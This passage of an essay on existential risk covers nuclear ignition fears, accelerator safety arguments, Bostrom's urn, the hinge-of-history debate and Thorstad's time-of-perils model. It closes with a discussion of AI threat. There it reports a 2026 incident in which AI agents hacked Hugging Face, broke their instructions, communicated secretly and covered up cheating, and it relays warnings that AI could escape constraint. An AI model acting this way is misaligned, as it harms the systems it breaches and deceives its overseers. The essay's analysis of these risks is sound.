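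The safety factor, their term for the ratio of losses to gains, shrank as the temperature rose, to only about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. But no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. According to the report, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then a further loss of energy from electrons to light would have stopped the reaction.

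In a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quoted on the website Physics Forums, Bethe said Konopinski had shown that setting the atmosphere on fire was "incredibly impossible". The 1946 report, which came after the United States had already exploded several bombs, was more cautious. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that Konopinski and his co-authors mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

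Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, gave a third version. The writer Pearl Buck reported that he had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this number, because the physicists were asking whether a reaction was possible, not how often it would happen. If the figure had been real, the risk would have been large. With more than two billion people alive, a chance of three in a million is equivalent to more than 6,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations.

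The fear came back in the 1970s, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an essay about it, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). By then the evidence was far better than in 1945, and it included atmospheric tests of hydrogen bombs thousands of times as powerful as the first bomb.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Particle accelerators caused a similar scare around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to smash gold nuclei together. The laboratory commissioned a report, which concluded that cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions many times and would almost certainly have triggered any such disaster by then. This kind of argument was stronger than the one about nitrogen because it did not require a detailed theory of what would happen in the machine.

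Even so, Tegmark and Bostrom thought that observation selection effects left a gap in this reassurance, which they tried to close with their argument from the Earth's late formation. Adrian Kent and two other physicists found loopholes in the first version of that argument. Much later, Thomas argued that the gap was not real. The accelerators were probably safe on all of these accounts, but several careful people had made mistakes about why.

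This matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The total chance of a disaster is

(chance if the argument is sound) × (chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed) × (chance that it is flawed).

Suppose a safety argument gives a risk of one in a trillion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be one in a million. The possibility of error then adds one in a billion to the total risk, which is a thousand times the calculated figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change that total, so only a better check on the argument would help.

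Los Alamos itself made such an error. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected one form of lithium, lithium-6, to fuel it and the other, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But lithium-7 did contribute, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Ord observes that physicists of the period made two major calculations about thermonuclear reactions, one about whether the air would ignite and one about this fuel, and got only one of them right. He does not conclude that the air had a 50 per cent chance of catching fire. Konopinski and his co-authors had allowed a margin for error by exaggerating nitrogen's reactivity, while the designers of Castle Bravo had left out a reaction.

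A flaw in a safety argument does not make disaster likely, because it only returns us to what we would have believed without the argument. For most strange proposals, that means expecting no disaster. We should worry more when the proposed danger was plausible to begin with and when every check on it relies on the same assumption.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes invention as a whole rather than one technology at a time. He compares it to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far. People cannot put balls back, because they rarely forget how to make something.

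Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. Suppose a 1930s physicist had discovered that anyone could release nuclear energy by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would have used this to destroy cities, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. In reality, a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce. Bostrom argues that physicists could not have known this before they did the research.

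He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing great harm, the world cannot reliably solve its collective problems, and at least some people would be willing to use a destructive technology. The death of 15 per cent of the world's population would count as devastation, so a black ball need not cause extinction, and the world might recover from one.

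Critics object to treating discoveries as fixed, separate balls in an urn. The physicist David Deutsch argues that one discovery can change the effects of another, so drawing a white ball (a beneficial discovery) may turn a black one (a catastrophic discovery) white, as a vaccine does to a disease. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that growing complexity could cause civilisation to collapse without any black ball.

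A third difficulty is that useful and harmful techniques may lie too close together to separate. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes a 1955 article in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". If he was right, inventors cannot simply avoid the dangerous technologies. Clancy also describes economic models in which people spend more on safety as they become richer. In those models, the same invention may be more dangerous to a poor society than to a rich one, so the danger depends on when it is invented.

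The critics weaken the urn as a model but do not refute the hypothesis, since defences may still come too late, as they would have in Bostrom's imaginary 1930s. However, the urn is little help in judging when a danger will arise. We cannot learn from it how many black balls there are or how soon someone will draw one, and the example of easy bombs shows only that we could not have known beforehand how easy they would be to make.

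### How often do such technologies arrive?

One could try to estimate the rate from history instead. Suppose new technologies capable of causing extinction arrive at random, at an average of λ per century. In the 81 years since 1945 we should expect 0.81λ of them, and the chance of seeing exactly *k* is

e^(−0.81λ) (0.81λ)^*k* / *k*!

The table excludes rates that would make the actual count very surprising. It includes every rate that gives at least a 2.5 per cent chance of a count this high or higher and at least a 2.5 per cent chance of a count this low or lower.

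| Arrivals since 1945 | Compatible rates per century |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 4.6 |
| One | 0.03 to 7 |
| Three | 0.8 to 11 |

With one arrival, the chance of at least one more in the next hundred years could be anywhere from 3 to 99.9 per cent. Counting two more arrivals rules out the very low rates, but the rate could still be anywhere from less than one per century to about one every nine years.

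People also disagree about how many technologies could cause extinction. Counting only existing weapons that could kill everyone would probably give zero. Counting anything that known science allows might give one, a huge arsenal of hydrogen bombs. Adding engineered diseases and advanced AI gives three, though that count may include dangers that experts fear but no one has shown to be possible. Adding mirror life would put an organism that may never exist in the same list as weapons that governments have built in the tens of thousands.

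The estimated rate also depends on the start date. We begin the count in 1945 because of the bomb, so including the bomb as an arrival makes the rate look too high. If the count began in 1845, one arrival would give a range of about 0.01 to 3 per century. Starting with the first humans would bring the rate close to zero, but very few people did scientific research for most of that time. The rate has surely risen with the amount of research, but there are too few arrivals to tell how steeply.

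### Dating the danger from forecasts

The economist Clancy asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it may soon let more people design viruses deadlier than any in nature. In his model, the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumps at a certain date. He calls the years after that date "the time of perils", borrowing Sagan's phrase but applying it only to biological dangers. Faster science improves health and raises incomes sooner, but it also brings that date forward.

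He uses the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether forecasters expect such a jump. Its participants estimated the chance that a disease would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100, with separate estimates for genetically engineered diseases and all others. For engineered diseases, the median superforecaster gave 0.25, 1.5 and 4 per cent, and the median specialist gave 1.22, 8 and 10.25 per cent. Converting these totals into average yearly risks shows when the forecasters thought the danger would be greatest.

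| Period | Engineered, superforecasters | Engineered, specialists | Other diseases, superforecasters | Other diseases, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.21% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

Both groups expected the risk from engineered diseases to roughly double after 2030. The superforecasters expected no such rise for other diseases, which fits Clancy's picture well. The specialists' forecasts fit it less well because they expected the risk from other diseases to rise too. Their figures also imply that the danger from engineered diseases falls to a seventh of its peak after 2050. They may have expected better defences, or people may just find it hard to give consistent answers for different dates.

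These forecasts cannot show which year the jump would happen. The superforecasters' figures fit equally well with a rise to 0.06 per cent a year at the start of 2031 or with a risk that stays at 0.03 per cent until 2041 and then rises to about 0.09 per cent. A single date is also a simplification, since the table of past technologies suggests that dangers often build up over decades.

Each year that the jump is delayed would avoid about a 1 in 3,000 chance of a pandemic on this scale by the superforecasters' figures, or about a 1 in 500 chance by the specialists' figures. This assumes that the dangerous period would not also end a year later.

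Clancy tests two extreme cases. In the first, the danger is about to begin and only an immediate pause in science would prevent it, so slowing science has the greatest possible benefit. In the second, it is too late to prevent the danger, so slowing science would sacrifice medicines and income without delaying the danger, and might also delay defences against it.

For pandemics that civilisation survives, he finds that his main result holds whichever date he uses. The benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15 per cent of people per year on average, and the forecasts are far below that. Even if each engineered pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, the increase that the specialists expected after 2030 would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly death rate.

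The risk of extinction changes the answer to whether science should go faster, but mainly because specialists and superforecasters disagree about its size. Clancy estimates that the specialists' figure for the yearly risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the specialists' figure and values the future at more than a hundred years of present-day welfare should not want science to go faster. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure would have to value the future far more to reach the same conclusion. The choice between the two figures matters more than whether the danger starts ten years earlier or later, and Clancy himself leans towards the superforecasters.

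### From possible to built

Observers can judge an emerging danger better by tracking what its builders still need than by trying to predict when it will arrive. Once chemists had discovered fission, anyone who knew what a bomb still required could watch for signs of progress. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. After 1945, nuclear tests were hard to hide, and observers could use the growth of the arsenals to judge how far the danger had spread.

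With CFCs, the signs were production figures and measurements of the air. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs over the Atlantic, far from any factory. Molina and Rowland concluded from this that the chemicals were building up.

Advances in biology leave fewer traces than nuclear programs do. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main barrier to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, whereas a terrorist who wanted a nuclear weapon would struggle to get the material. Inspectors can look for a uranium plant, but they cannot easily tell when a laboratory has learned a new skill. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues think there would be few reliable early warnings of mirror life.

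One possible sign that a technology is getting close is that experts describe the remaining obstacles as a list of tasks rather than as unknown discoveries. Kate Adamala, who once worked towards mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could already draw up such a list. But Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that a living mirror organism is far beyond present-day science. Nobody has yet built an ordinary cell that lives and reproduces entirely from non-living parts, so progress towards one would support Adamala's view.

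Another sign would be a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to go on, because mirror ribosomes might produce useful medicines more cheaply, and he sees a large gap between a molecular machine and a living thing. Sebastian Oehm signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. He told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small step across it would put the world at risk.

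## Is it suspicious that the dangerous period should be now, and will it end?

Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries and could last for many thousands more, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we lived in the most important one. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks anyone who concludes that we do has probably made a mistake. His argument is a good reason to doubt that people alive now are the most influential who will ever live, but a much weaker reason to doubt that this century is dangerous.

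Nobody knows whether the danger will pass. If the risk is high and stays high, humanity probably has a short future, and Thorstad shows that making one century safer would then be worth surprisingly little.

### The hinge of history

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought the next few centuries would be the most dangerous, and that people who got through them could spread across the galaxy. MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) examines the bolder claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that will have an astronomical number of members over its lifetime. He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing them for later.

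He starts from what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, which is that, before looking at other evidence, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If *m* out of *n* people have some property, your prior for having it should be *m*/*n*. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot's prior for being among the 100 funniest people there should be 100 in 5.4 million.

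If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and only a billion people live in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. MacAskill also tries a much lower figure, 100 trillion. Even then, the prior for being among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million. To raise it to 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9, someone would need evidence with a Bayes factor of

100,000,000 / 9 ≈ 11 million,

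which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. By comparison, he says, a good randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians treat 100 as decisive. The case for living at the hinge of history consists of informal arguments about the future, and he doubts that these could be worth millions.

A low prior is not always a problem. Any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet nobody doubts the order they see dealt. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in every suit, we suspect that the dealer did not shuffle. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but the perfect order has another explanation that is not wildly improbable. MacAskill calls claims like this "fishy", and thinks the hinge claim is one of them because bad reasoning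 would explain it so well.

He put rough numbers on this in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Suppose the prior probability that this is the most influential century is 1 in 100,000. If it is, people will certainly see evidence that seems to show it. If it isn't, they might still see such evidence 1 per cent of the time, because early Christians, people in the Reformation and those who fought in the world wars could all have thought their own time was the most influential. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises the probability to only about 1 in 1,000.

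MacAskill also quotes Li Si, a philosopher who told the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin that his chance to conquer his rivals was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The ruler unified China, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

The figure of 1 per cent is a guess, and it treats all such evidence alike. Li Si had political reasons for his opinion, while Ord can point to weapons that no earlier century had. Ord's evidence is therefore much better at distinguishing our time from the past, but it does not help distinguish our time from later centuries, which may have worse weapons.

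### Influence is not risk

A time can be dangerous without being influential. The people who lived through the Toba eruption may have been in great danger but could do nothing about it. MacAskill's measure of influence also depends on what people know, so a generation would not count as influential if it could have saved humanity but had no way of knowing how.

His prior of 1 in 100 million therefore does not apply to the claim that this century has a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe. Any number of centuries could be that dangerous, whereas only a million people can be among the million most influential.

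The prior does matter for anyone who also expects humanity to have a very long future. A species that faced a 1 in 6 risk of extinction every century would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of surviving fifty centuries. If humanity lasts a million centuries, very dangerous ones must be rare, so someone placed in a century at random would be unlikely to land in one. Someone who thinks that the risk is high and that humanity will probably die out soon doesn't have to believe that we happen to live in one of those rare centuries.

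MacAskill's warning about biased reasoning applies to risk as well as influence. He admits that it would help people like him, who want the world to do more to prevent extinction, if others thought the risk was high. New dangers are also easier to picture than those of the distant past or future. These are reasons to check the arguments for high risk carefully, but we cannot work out from them how far to lower any particular estimate.

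### Should early times get a higher prior?

Ord replied in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that MacAskill's argument depends mostly on its prior, and that this prior is the wrong one. Some events, such as extinction, can happen only once. If such an event has a 1 per cent chance in every century that humanity reaches, it has a 1 per cent chance of happening in the first century but only a 0.37 per cent chance of happening in the hundredth, because it may have happened already. A prior over which century is decisive should therefore favour early centuries.

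When the chance of extinction per century is unknown, Ord suggests using the rule of succession, which gives about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. He would rather count human lives than centuries, since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived were alive when he wrote. That raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with a variant of the rule that he prefers. Ordinary evidence could then raise it above 1 in 10.

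MacAskill objected that the same method gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person to live would have to assign a 50 per cent chance to being the strongest person ever, even if she knew billions would follow. If she knew there would be exactly three people, the probabilities for the three would add up to only 75 per cent, though one of them must be the strongest. The answer also depends on when the count starts, as it does for nuclear war.

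Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the future population is very uncertain or where an early event rules out later ones. That is a fair reply for extinction, but not for strength. But he acknowledged that his prior, counted in centuries, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now. Another commenter pointed out that both priors have a poor record. Under MacAskill's, it would have been almost incredible that people would reach the Moon so early in humanity's possible history, and under Ord's, very surprising that they took so long.

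Counting lives also makes sense only for dangers that people create. Asteroids do not hit the Earth more often when more people are alive, and humanity's long survival implies that natural risk is far less than 1 in 20 per century. For human-made dangers, a larger population means more inventors and more people who might misuse an invention, but nobody has shown that the risk grows in proportion to population.

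### Does the argument assume that we survive?

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raises a more basic objection, that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and spread to other stars. If we knew this version was true, we would have no urgent need to prevent extinction this century, because we would know it wasn't going to happen. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is unusually uncertain.

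Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which changes the prior a great deal. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live in the future. The prior for being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average *N*.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90 per cent chance that a trillion trillion people will follow. The average *N* is enormous, and 1 divided by it is about 1 in a million trillion. But in the short future *N* is only 7,700, so the average of 1/*N* is at least

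0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000.

If we ask about centuries instead of people, a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last gives at least a 10 per cent prior that it is the most influential one left, because if it is the last, it is the only one left.

This reply shows that a low prior for being special cannot rule out a high risk of extinction, but it gives no reason to believe the risk is high, since the 10 per cent is an assumption. A commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* had also noted that, under Ord's prior, the higher probability that we are the most influential comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. If trillions of people follow us, it is still very unlikely that we are the most influential.

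MacAskill's second argument does not depend on the prior. He thinks influence has grown over time, mainly because people have learned more. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing about most threats to humanity and held moral views that we now reject, so it would have been better for him to pass his money on to us. By the same reasoning, we should pass ours on to people who will know more than we do.

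Mogensen replies that this argument implies that we are the most influential people so far, which the self-sampling assumption also makes unlikely. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. If ordinary historical evidence can overcome that prior, informal arguments are sometimes stronger than MacAskill allows. Mogensen also points out that the value of investing may have risen along with the value of spending. If so, the trend is no reason to wait.

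### Which centuries should we compare?

How suspicious the coincidence is depends on which centuries we compare ours with. For each group of centuries, the table starts with an equal prior probability that each one is the most dangerous, and shows how strong the evidence would have to be to raise the probability for ours to 50%.

| Compared with | Centuries, including ours | Prior for ours | Bayes factor for an even chance |
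|---|---|---|---|
| All past centuries of *Homo sapiens* | about 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| All future centuries, if humanity lasts a million more | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| The next nine centuries | 10 | 1 in 10 | 9 |
| The twentieth century | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

Direct evidence can easily yield a Bayes factor as large as 2,000. Nobody disputes that people in the Stone Age had no nuclear weapons and could not engineer a virus. How dangerous these technologies are is still an open question, and we can't answer it by counting the centuries without them.

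Comparing this century with all future ones is much harder because we know almost nothing about them. Anyone who claims that no later century will be as dangerous as this one needs a theory of why danger will fall, and the prior is a good reason to demand a strong theory. But few decisions depend on that claim. A government deciding whether to regulate mirror life needs to know how large the danger is now, which doesn't depend on whether a later century will be more dangerous.

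MacAskill recognises that the distant future may not matter for decisions, so he considers the next thousand years instead. He still thinks it unlikely that people today can do the most good, because the reasons to think our time is special apply equally to the next few centuries. If a later century offers better opportunities, he argues, people should save their resources for it. This argument is strong for money that could help at either time, but weaker when the danger is extinction, because nobody can use the savings if humanity dies out first.

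If the comparison covers only the time since nuclear weapons appeared, there is no coincidence to explain. Humanity has had the power to destroy itself for at most 81 years, so any dangerous period that began with it would still be recent. Ord's claim that this century is more dangerous than the last then depends on newer technologies, and the priors neither support nor undermine it.

### The time of perils

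In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan imagined the same story on many planets. Life develops slowly, intelligent beings appear, and they discover science, which soon gives them the power to save and to take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations then "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through what Sagan called the time of perils, while others perish. He did not claim that most survive.

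Ord opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* with this passage and argues that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. He puts the total risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and almost two-thirds of that comes from artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with ours. He puts the risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 and the risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he says there is a "very appreciable chance that this is the end".

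Other estimates are similarly high. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by 2100, though a collapse need not be an existential catastrophe. At a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford in 2008, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent. The participants were probably more worried than most experts, so this figure adds little independent support for Ord's.

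Ord calls this level of risk unsustainable because humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten such centuries and a 2.6 per cent chance of surviving twenty. These figures don't show whether the period will end in safety or in destruction. If the estimate is too high, people might live for thousands of years with a lower risk that never goes away.

### What is one safer century worth?

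It seems obvious that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce the danger. Thorstad uses a simple model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to show that this can be false. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century has the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

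If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives it, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

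*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving the risk brings the same gain whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future it saves is worth only 5 centuries on average, so the gain is half a century. Halving a risk of 2 per cent adds just 1 point but saves a future worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century.

Half a century of everyone's lives is still a great deal. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing the risk has *astronomical* value, far above that of anything else people could do. In his model, an action that cut the risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

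Pessimism weakens the case further if we measure the reduction in percentage points. Cutting the risk by 1 point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20 per cent, but 0.5 centuries when it is 2 per cent.

The model leaves out progress, and future centuries may be better or have more people. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to how many centuries away it is. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is then worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 50 times as much if it is 0.2 per cent. In the original model, with a 20 per cent risk, even cutting the risk by 10 per cent in *every* century would be worth only about 0.56 times as much as the present century.

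The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in each of the next *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level. The table shows how many centuries a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth.

| Dangerous centuries (*N*) | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
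| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value is very high only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. The last column assumes a later risk of 0.01 per cent per century, which equals Ord's estimate of natural risk alone, so people would have to remove practically all human-made risk to reach it. This is why Ord can be pessimistic about this century and still think that reducing its risk matters enormously, as long as he is optimistic about the centuries after it.

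### Why would the danger fall?

In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* makes the weaker claim that the hypothesis is not well supported. He argues that people think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and that future technology will probably be even more powerful. We should therefore expect the risk to rise unless we have some reason to think otherwise. He examines three reasons people have given for expecting it to fall.

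Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who still has to learn patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that they do not explain why humanity would become wiser soon or how that would reduce the risk so much. Some countries already have more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. He infers that it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, which is far less than the hypothesis requires.

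That inference is too quick, because a government with twenty times as much reason to act might reduce a danger by much more or much less than twenty times, depending on what it can do. For example, rivals who build weapons out of fear of each other might stop altogether if they had a common government. Governments have also reduced some dangers without any general rise in wisdom, by limiting CFCs and dismantling most of their nuclear warheads. But neither success lowered the risk from technologies that came later, and the hypothesis requires the total risk to fall.

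In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, existential risk first rises as the economy grows and then falls towards zero, as some economists think pollution does when countries become rich. As people get richer, each extra unit of consumption benefits them less, while they have more to lose if they die. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has several doubts. In the model, risk comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather let others pay, and voters care more about the next few years than about the distant future.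 The later version of the model, by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, makes risk depend on technology, which answers much of the first doubt.

The remaining hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but if Ord's figures are right, removing all natural risk would reduce the total risk only from about 16.67 to 16.66 per cent. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars could hold out against an artificial intelligence that had taken over the Earth, and he thinks terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth with a disease could probably send it to Mars too.

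A self-sufficient colony would give more protection against accidents. Because the journey to Mars takes months, many diseases would be noticed on the way, and a nuclear winter on Earth would not affect Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer still, but building them would probably take thousands of years.

### Replies to Thorstad

A time of perils seems less strange when compared with the alternatives. Humanity's long survival shows that the average risk used to be low. Anyone who thinks the risk is now high therefore already accepts one sudden change, and must believe that the risk will either stay high or fall again. The view that it will stay high requires only one change instead of two, which counts in its favour. But a transition risk can also pass without people becoming wiser, once they have learned to handle the new technology or found that it was harmless.

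Economic growth is another reason to think our time is unusual. The world economy has been growing by about 3.5 per cent a year. MacAskill calculates that if it grew by only 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be about 10^19 economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must end, and when it does, dangerous inventions will probably arrive more slowly. He considers this the strongest argument that we live at an unusually influential time.

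However, a limit of 10,000 years is too distant to help much. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving that long. Growth may slow much sooner, and MacAskill cites evidence that it already has in the richest countries. But slower invention would not remove the weapons people already had, and the yearly risk from them could continue indefinitely.

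Someone who doubts the hypothesis may still have to take it seriously. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent per century forever, and a 1 per cent chance that it falls to 0.01 per cent after two centuries. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160 ≈ 1.7 centuries,

or 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay constant. Almost all of that value comes from the possibility that seems unlikely. Thorstad could reply that such a quick and complete fall deserves much less than 1 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would add only 0.0016 centuries. The disagreement is therefore about how improbable the hypothesis is, and showing that the arguments for it are weak does not settle that.

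*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the view that advanced artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that could manage the other risks. Thorstad says this view raises too many questions to settle in one paper. The omission is large, because Ord attributes most of the present risk to artificial intelligence.

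## Does this history help to show whether AI is the largest threat?

Humanity's long survival is not evidence that artificial intelligence is either safe or dangerous, because advanced AI has existed for almost none of that time. To judge whether AI is the largest threat, people have to study AI itself, and those who have done so disagree widely. In two of the best-known comparisons, AI is the most likely cause of human extinction this century. But some of the same forecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and they estimated that it was the larger danger up to 2030.

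### What a long record leaves open

Our ancestors did not face AI, so the recency claim is a good answer to the argument people sometimes make that humanity will come through AI because it came through plagues, ice ages and world wars.

Humanity's survival in the few years since AI became capable is very weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI systems able to carry out long tasks on their own have existed for three years and carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction each year. Humanity would still have had a 73 per cent chance of surviving. Someone who initially thought this rate and a rate near zero equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of 42 per cent. If AI is a transition risk, and the danger begins only with systems that nobody has built yet, surviving these three years is almost no evidence about the size of the risk.

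However, the same answer applies to every new invention. Humanity has no long record of surviving quantum computers or gene therapy, and few people expect either to end humanity. The recency claim removes a bad reason for confidence about AI, but it gives no reason to single AI out. That would require an explanation of what AI could do that other new technologies could not.

### The nuclear precedent

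In 2023, when warnings about AI were common in the news, Torres guessed that those who called it an existential risk were exaggerating the danger, as people had in the 1950s when they feared that hydrogen bombs would kill everyone. Torres also admitted that a thousand failed prophecies do not guarantee that the next will fail.

How much past failed warnings count against a new one depends on which ones we include. Scientists who understood the technology raised the fears about fallout, the burning atmosphere and particle accelerators. If only those three cases are comparable, the rule of succession gives the next such warning a 1 in 5 chance of being right. If we add a thousand religious and political prophecies of doom, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000.

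Scientists stopped fearing extinction by fallout because they did the calculations, not because earlier predictions of doom had been wrong. Nobody can yet do anything similar for AI. In the same period, scientists also worried too little about the smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war.

Torres makes a better argument, which is that killing everyone is hard. Many people in remote places would survive a nuclear war because nobody would have a reason to attack them and missiles can't track down survivors.

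Joe Benton worked on safety at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, until the end of August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says he expects that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any living person. He warns that their drives may differ from those of the people overseeing them, and that nobody may be able to constrain what they can do. If he is right, living somewhere remote would protect people much less than it would in a nuclear war, because an AI trying to kill everyone could change its plan when people resisted and keep looking for those it had missed.

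This reply shows that the analogy with the bomb may fail, but not that any AI will have such a goal or the means to pursue it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* expresses doubt that AI systems can act on motives of their own. Its writers have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental predictions of catastrophe, and in their experience new risks usually look much more like old ones than people admit.

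Both sides cite a 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton takes this as a sign of worse to come. The Breakthrough writers agree that the agents broke their instructions, communicated secretly and covered up cheating, but see little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition. They still find the incident concerning, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

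Volition may matter less than this dispute suggests. A chess program can respond to every move and beat the best human players without wanting anything in the human sense. An AI pursuing a harmful goal would need the same ability to adapt, but in a much more complicated world. The Hugging Face agents got around obstacles to complete a task, but that falls far short of pursuing a goal while governments and companies do everything they can to stop it.

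### RAND's search for a way AI could kill everyone

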